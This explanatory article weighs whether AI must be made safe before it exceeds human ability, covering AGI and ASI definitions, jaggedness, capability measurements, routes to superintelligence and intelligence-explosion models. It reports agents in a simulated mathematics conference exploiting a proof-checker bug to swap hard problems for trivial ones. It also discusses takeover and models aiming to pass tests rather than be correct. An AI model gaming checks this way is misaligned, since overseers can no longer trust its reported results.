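# Must AI be made safe before it surpasses human intelligence, and what would the transition look like?

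## What "more capable than humans" means and how far AI had got by December 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Until a few years ago, most such programs did one job each. The leading systems of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6, are general, so one model can write software, draft contracts and do research mathematics. Many of the largest AI companies want to build systems that match people across intellectual work, and some researchers expect AI to go far past that level. Some argue that developers have to work out how to make such a system safe before they build it, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Others expect a slower change, with time to improve safety along the way.

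*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines two levels of AI capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

The distance from AGI to ASI is very large. To count as ASI, a system has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It should also need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Such a group is about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Experts with open-ended time and technology could first build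 a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem, so nothing could ever surpass them.

The range of tasks matters as much as the size of the group. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not qualify because each is superhuman at only one task. A system that matched a good expert in every field would not qualify either; Genewein and colleagues place it between AGI and ASI.

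These informal definitions rest on a formal measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also helped write the report, published in 2007. It scores an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose. Simpler tasks count for more, because a task's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it makes intelligence a continuous quantity, and the human level is not a special point on the scale.

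Other people define "AGI" differently, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, considered AGI to be here already.

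### Why there is no single moment of surpassing

Even with one definition, no date will mark the point at which AI overtakes people, because its abilities are so uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call them. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word to a study co-written by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, and illustrates it with an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The AI could converse fluently with customers, but it also told them to send payment to an account it had made up, sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, and told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

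Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index to measure this. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, z = (x − μ)/σ, is how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. They cap extreme values, for instance at 3 in either direction, and the index is the standard deviation of the z-values across all tasks. A model that is equally far ahead of people at every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far behind at every task.

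Their worked example uses two tests and two Google models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a competition mathematics exam and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above the average on the exam and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.91. The newer model was both stronger and smoother, mainly because it had caught up on the puzzles. Two tests are far too few to show that AI in general is getting smoother, but they do show that the same model can be well ahead of most people on one task and well behind them on another.

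It follows that a system that has reached the human median on its weaker tasks will be far above it on its stronger ones. Genewein and colleagues accordingly expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things. A system's general capability is therefore a poor guide to its dangers, because a model that breaks into computers better than any person is a hazard whether or not it can run a shop.

### What AI could do in late 2026

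AI's best results are now very advanced. Genewein and colleagues list two AI-produced proofs, one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and another showing that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In software, AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and it found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Standard tests are becoming too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series as the visual puzzles that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed.

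METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for the tasks at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, recounts that the longest horizon was about five hours in January 2026, when she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new Claude model had reached about twelve hours, and she called her guess much too conservative. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person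 about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

These hours are uncertain because METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it has estimated the human time instead of measuring it. For the Claude model of early March, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

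The larger doubt is whether the time horizon carries over to ordinary work. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and people did this better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models eleven tasks from its own daily work, with about as much context as a new employee would get and one attempt at each. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model could reliably meet the institute's standard. The models were good at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing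 informative experiments and interpreting the results. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two newest leading models alongside four others, and again none passed.

Data from inside OpenAI support this. The company's agents (models that carry out a job over many steps) finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on the training of new models, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

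In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. From benchmark scores, he estimates that on 1 September AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times the length he draws from OpenAI's internal data, which would be about twelve minutes. His estimate depends on converting a general index of AI ability into METR's hours, and some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff delegated may have been impossible for anyone. Still, if the conversion were wrong by a factor of ten, a thirteenfold gap would remain. The twelve-minute figure is also compatible with the 46% success rate on afternoon-long jobs. If AI finishes nearly half of those jobs but fails many short ones, something other than length is probably causing the failures.

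A likely cause is the way developers train these models. Epoch AI found that recent progress has sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. A choice of research direction can't be checked as quickly. But models are improving in their weak areas too. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. Mantell and Stewart report that at the strategy card game Slay the Spire, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

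In December 2026, AI outperforms the median person on much of the cognitive work tested so far, and is arguably close to AGI as Google DeepMind defines it. It is well short of ASI, which would have to outperform whole professions in almost every field.

### Learned goals, alignment and takeover

Developers train a model such as Claude rather than writing its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text, correcting the numbers slightly after each error. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the numbers towards whatever earned a high score. Any goals that result are spread through the numbers, so developers cannot find them stated in any one place,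 even with an exact copy of every number. Watching the model gives only limited evidence of its goals, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model rewarded when its programs pass tests may have learned to aim for correct programs or only for passing tests, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour until a test is faulty. Researchers can trace what some parts of a network do, but they cannot yet determine its goals by examining those parts.

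Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend, and a system that fails this is misaligned. The consequences can range from a chatbot that flatters its users to a takeover, in which AI systems gain control against human wishes and humans cannot take it back. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which might last months or decades.

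Hardly anyone defends releasing a superintelligence that nobody can control. OpenAI has written that no one should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this requires more technical work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company's chief scientist thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed. People disagree about how much they must know in advance and how much they can learn from systems already in use. The answer depends largely on how the transition unfolds. People would have time to fix problems if it were slow and the failures were small, but they might not get a second attempt if it were fast.

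People also differ over what there is to lose. So far, humans have been the most capable thinkers, have been needed, and have been in charge. Together these make up human centrality, but humans can lose any one of them and keep the others. Machines have been the best Go players for years, and people still run the tournaments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents there took on much of the daily coding in 2026 while people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People could also be in charge without being needed, like the owner of an estate with a good steward.

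A catastrophe here means human extinction, mass death or a permanent takeover, which is different from humans losing their central place. A permanent takeover would end human control by definition, but people could also willingly hand over one decision after another and live long, comfortable lives. Mass death could happen while humans still hold their central place, because a system that is worse than people at most things could still help someone kill a great many of them through the one thing it does well.

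## Why human ability is unlikely to be a ceiling: Google DeepMind's routes to superintelligence

Whether AI would stop at the level of a typical person or keep improving matters for safety, because people can check the work of a system about as capable as themselves much more easily than the work of one far more capable. Genewein and colleagues make the fullest current case that AI would keep improving. They find it implausible that progress would stall at exactly the human level. With low confidence, they think AI will more likely either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly through AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They also think the possibility of superintelligence within a decade or two is hard to dismiss.

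### What AI gains from more computing power

Developers have an AI system's complete program, which nobody has for a brain, so they can pause the system, copy it, or run it on any computer that is powerful enough. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages over biological minds that follow from this, all of which grow with computing power.

Today's models can read several books in seconds, and faster computers let them take in and produce more. Their internal reasoning also speeds up, because a bigger machine can do each step faster or do many steps at once. Working memory grows with the hardware, and models have already memorised large parts of the internet. An AI system can also move from one computer to another, perhaps while it is running, so it gains from every improvement in chips.

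The ability to copy AI systems may matter most. Raising and training a human expert takes decades, but the owner of an expert AI system can duplicate it, along with everything it has learned, as many times as the available computers allow. Each copy can store what it saw and did for the others to learn from, and identical copies can average the changes that learning makes to their internal numbers. With more computers, more copies can learn at once and benefit from what the others have learned.

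Digital minds also have drawbacks. Brains use much less energy, and Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people think deeply partly because they communicate slowly. Since people can exchange so little information, they have to build rich internal models of the world and of each other, which a machine with fast connections may never need to do. AI models seem to learn some human concepts from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

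### How fast computing power is growing

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Better hardware has raised computing power per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Multiplying these gives a yearly growth factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. If effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, it would be ten billion times larger.

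Investment is the trend least likely to last that long. At 2.5 times a year, it would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade, and an annual budget of $20 billion would grow to more than the present output of the world economy. But if spending stopped growing and the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 3.4 million-fold in a decade. The algorithmic figure may also be too low, since a more recent estimate is six times a year.

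Better hardware and algorithms also make AI cheaper to run. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work fell only fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years and under $1,000 after ten. At that rate, a small business could soon afford an AGI that only a government could afford at first.

Nobody knows how much this growth would improve AI's abilities. If each equal step in ability took ten times as much computing, tenfold annual growth would produce only one step a year. But Genewein and colleagues point out that more computing would matter even if individual models stopped improving. Suppose the first AGI is so expensive its owners can run only 1,000 copies. With tenfold annual growth, they could run 100 million copies five years later, or a million copies at a hundred times the speed.

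### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Developers could continue *scaling*, which means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power. This is the only route with a record that forecasters can extrapolate, and so far performance has improved quite predictably with scale. Raw computing power alone is not enough. Even in chess, a program that tries to examine every continuation soon runs out of time, and strong programs win by ignoring unpromising moves. Scaling has worked because large models learn such shortcuts from data.

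*New paradigms* would change the training method itself. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that today's method is not enough for AGI, and many are working on additions, such as letting models keep learning after their training ends. A true paradigm shift would be a larger change, such as a completely different architecture or hardware that works more like neurons. Such shifts are almost impossible to forecast. A better method's advantages may also appear only at a large scale, which would be expensive to reach with chips and software designed for today's method.

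*Collectives* of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single member did. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, and AI systems could divide up work in a similar way, either under central direction or through a market. The head of an all-AI company could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. But the effort needed for coordination may grow quickly with the size of the group. Human groups also benefit from members knowing different things, and it is uncertain whether a million copies of one model would gain as much from working together.

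The last route is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen. AI systems could write better algorithms and design better chips. They could produce data, proofs and tools that their successors learn from. They could also specialise, and use the resources this saves to support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human division of labour, arguing that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while also growing his own food. Weak forms of recursive self-improvement already exist, since AI helps to write research code and design chips. Whether the process would speed up or slow down depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

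These routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help another. For instance, a more efficient algorithm lets the same computers run a larger collective.

### What could slow them down

Genewein and colleagues describe seven frictions. They do not know which of them would stop progress for years and which would only slow it.

| Friction | What would go wrong | Routes it would slow |
|---|---|---|
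| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Scaling; recursive improvement that relies on AI-made data |
| Cost and natural resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep up | Scaling; collectives; the experiments behind recursive improvement |
| Limits of neural networks | The present method stops short of AGI or soon after it | Mainly scaling |
| Harder research | Each new idea takes more effort to find | New paradigms; recursive improvement |
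| Abstraction barrier | AI can recombine human concepts but not form new ones | Scaling; recursive improvement |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough to improve it | Scaling; recursive improvement |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments, companies or the public hold AI back | Any of the four |

AI developers may be close to the *data wall*, the point where they run out of high-quality text for training. One estimate puts it later this decade. Models can write more text, but a model trained repeatedly on its own raw output tends to get worse. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, avoided this problem because the result of each game helped distinguish good play from bad. Simulations and computer-checked proofs provide a similar test, but much ordinary writing does not.

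*Cost* need not stop progress if AI brings in enough money for its owners to pay for the next round of chips and power stations. Engineering problems could still hinder progress, because chips in larger systems spend more of their time waiting for data from each other. The *limits of neural networks* are harder to judge. Today's models still invent facts and follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Each generation has done somewhat better on such problems without any change in the basic method.

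For *harder research*, Genewein and colleagues cite a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many researchers in about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from increased spending, so if spending stayed constant, it would take closer to two years. Either is much faster than training people, although the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

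The *abstraction barrier* is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, that today's models inherit concepts such as force from human writing and cannot discover such concepts themselves. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no single person with the same library could have done it either. The theory took generations of scientists, which is why Genewein and colleagues suggest that large collectives of AI systems might surpass people even if each member stayed near the human level. A system that did form new concepts would still have to test them against the world, which could limit progress to the speed of experiments.

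The *evaluation problem* has already appeared on a small scale. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating. A developer who relied only on the checker's scores would have concluded that the agents were getting better at mathematics.

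*Deliberate slowdown* could follow a serious accident or a public backlash. But military and commercial rivalry discourage it, and Genewein and colleagues think effective international coordination may be unrealistic. They also assume that researchers will solve alignment well enough for development to continue, which they acknowledge is a large assumption. If it is wrong, misaligned systems might be of little use for automating research, which would also slow progress.

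Most of these frictions have no particular connection to human ability. A shortage of electricity or money might stop AI well below the human level or far above it, and it would be a coincidence if progress stopped exactly at that level. The exceptions arise because people supply the training data, the concepts or the judgements of quality. These frictions could plausibly hold a system near the level of the people it learns from, at least in fields where it has no other way to check its answers. Genewein and colleagues therefore conclude that several frictions would have to become hard barriers for progress to stop at exactly the human level.

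### What even a superintelligence could not do

A superintelligence would still face limits. No signal travels faster than light, and physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information and a maximum for how much information a given space can hold. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Some experiments have to run in real time, because nobody can simulate an economy or a living body precisely enough. Measurements are never exact, which limits what anyone can predict or control. Logic and mathematics also impose limits, since some problems take an impractical amount of computing and others can't be solved by any program.

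These limits do little to help forecast what a superintelligence could achieve. It could never play provably perfect chess, for example, because there are far too many possible games to search, but chess programs already beat every human by using good approximations. Nobody knows how good an approximation is possible for practical goals such as curing ageing, and Genewein and colleagues think that for many problems the only way to find out may be to try.

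### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers had already set out much of the underlying logic. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

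1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition this narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivially true.

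Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to do it faster. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but sixteen years later AI is arguably close to that level.

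The second premise depends on how people build AI, because some methods produce intelligence without offering a way to get more of it. Human reproduction produces intelligent people, but parents cannot easily improve the process to produce much more intelligent ones, and a more exact emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He expects machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm and train for longer. Developers build today's systems with machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Someone who rejects it must believe that humans are near the limit of possible intelligence, or that their ability to create intelligence does not extend beyond their own level. It would be surprising if evolution had recently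 reached such a limit.

For the third premise, Chalmers draws on the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine than people can, and the new machine could design a still better one. The argument works only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

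Chalmers finds the thesis somewhat plausible because small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they create. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while the average person invents nothing of importance. This is weak evidence about machines, and diminishing returns remain a serious possibility. They would limit how far AI surpasses people but would not keep it at the human level, because the first two premises are enough to imply that AI will surpass the most intelligent human.

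Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. People might choose not to build such systems, or prevent others from building them. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, perhaps because they saw that it was not in their interests. His argument therefore leaves plenty of room for human choice, although he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

### The evidence from games

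*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also argues from experience. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *The Problem* points out that once people automate a mental task, computers usually go on to do it far better than humans. Go programs, for example, went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, began with no knowledge of strategy and no human games to study, and surpassed every human player in three days.

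MIRI also gives reasons why human ability should not be a special limit for AI. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Human brains could not simply evolve to be larger, because bigger heads would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. Developers can often make an AI system bigger just by connecting more chips.

Games are strong evidence that human ability is not a ceiling, but weaker evidence that AI will pass through the human range quickly. Chess programs could beat amateurs in the 1960s but did not beat a world champion in a match until 1997. Go suits machines unusually well, because a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won. Progress may be slower where success is harder to measure. Even at the card game Slay the Spire, the best models still trail top human players.

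### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the best-known critics of the present approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. He has founded AMI Labs to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. In November 2026 a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny kind of superintelligence.

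Yann LeCun argues that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He told an audience in Seoul that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). This is good evidence that today's AI learns some things far less efficiently than people. It is a weaker objection to AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because their definition covers cognitive tasks and leaves out robotics.

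LeCun also argues that a language model's mistakes accumulate. A model writes one small piece of text at a time, and if each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces in a row are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a passage of 100 pieces would be error-free only 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 pieces almost never. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, whereas an agent can run its program, see it fail and fix it. AI has translated a 500,000-line program, which it could not have done if every mistake had ruined the result.

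LeCun doesn't believe in a human ceiling either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, proposes that the field aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. It argues that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play much better. LeCun's dispute with Google DeepMind is therefore mostly about method, and he expects to need what Genewein and colleagues call a new paradigm. Although he expects AI to surpass people, he sees little danger in it, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that extinction is nothing to worry about.

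### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All these arguments describe AI as becoming "more intelligent", as if intelligence were a single quantity. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even human intelligence is not general, because humans evolved to be good at a narrow range of tasks and do not notice the many others they cannot do. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method works best on every problem, and conclude that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replies that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these to learn more than a small fraction of what is possible.

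If they are right about people, a human ceiling looks even less likely, because there is no reason for machines to share the same narrow range. The theorem is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because it concerns performance across all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The measure behind Genewein and colleagues' definitions gives more weight to simple problems, so some agents are better overall on that measure, even if a specialist beats them at a particular task. Genewein and colleagues' definition also explicitly allows a superintelligence to consist of many specialists working together.

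The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint about Chalmers. After hearing him present the argument as a talk, Pigliucci wrote on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article does define them, but the definitions assume that different minds can be placed on a common scale. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other, such as a logarithmic one.

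He therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better programmers. It also requires that a large enough increase in this ability raise another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The second ability can improve in a different system, as long as better programmers can build systems that have it.

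It is still unclear how closely different abilities are connected. AI's uneven progress suggests that the connection is loose, but there seems to be some connection, because AI's judgement about experiments is improving along with its programming. If the connection stays loose, AI could far surpass people at writing and hacking software years before it could run a research programme.

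## AI that builds better AI: the intelligence explosion and the evidence from Anthropic

Help from AI could matter most in AI research, because that research produces better AI. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, with each machine designing a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

His argument implies that the machines would improve, but not how fast. They might race ahead within months, or improve slowly and level off. Toby Ord (2026), a researcher at Oxford University, works out the mathematics of the fastest possibilities in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work.

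### The growth equation

Many recent models of the process use the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly ability speeds up its own growth. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

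If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Ability would then reach infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The equation would stop fitting before that date, but it could still describe a very large rise in ability up to the point where it fails.

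Small differences in r have large effects. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives these results:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years, with a singularity at 7.7 years |

The value of r depends on two features of research, which the economist Charles Jones built into an equation for technological progress in 1995:

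dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if λ were 1, but raises it only about 1.4 times if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a β above zero, the percentage gain each year shrinks as the field advances. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too, and the supply of researchers with it.

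AI changes this because better AI is itself a larger supply of researchers. Let A now stand for how efficiently AI uses computers, and C for the computing power available. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, δC^λ is also constant, and the equation has the original form with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the researchers gained from each improvement more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and there is an explosion. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and progress slows down, even though AI does all the research.

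Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since A only measures how much work AI gets out of a computer. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Why the length of each round matters

The smooth equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, improvements come in rounds. Someone has to design and manufacture a chip, or train and test a model, before it can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It can be seconds if an AI is only rewriting the software around itself, months if it is improving how models are trained, and decades if the goal is a successor to today's chip-printing machines.

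If AI improves in separate rounds rather than continuously, its ability can grow explosively but never becomes infinite. Suppose each round adds the square of current ability, so that A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)². Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the next round takes it past three million. It stays finite because only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², starts from the same point and reaches infinity in the time the first round takes to get from 1 to 2.

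Ord proves that growth in rounds produces a singularity, reaching infinity by a finite date, if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. If the rounds last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If they last a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they add up to two years, and a gain of a single point per round is enough. A singularity therefore depends mainly on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and larger gains per round contribute little.

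The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI then takes over the research behind each doubling. The AI now runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed would become infinite after four years.

Now suppose that no round can be shorter than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so after three years and nine months computers are 16 times as fast. Solomonoff's version fits infinitely many doublings into the next three months, but with the limit, speed keeps doubling every three months, which is sixteenfold growth each year. After ten years computers would be about 540 million times as fast as at the start, compared with 32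 times if speed had kept doubling every two years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall towards zero. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as automation shortened each generation, continue for a while at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off. This makes a true singularity less likely than the economists' equation suggests, but it does little to reduce the danger. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without an explosion, each year would bring a decade of progress, and people would have a tenth of the time to notice and correct what went wrong.

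### What Anthropic measured inside the company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how much of this loop AI already carries out at the company. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and ignores their quality.

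In March, the company also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had concluded that a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

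These figures show that AI is supplying a lot of the labour (L in the growth equation), at least for programming. They don't determine λ, because eight times as much code might speed up research a lot or hardly at all.

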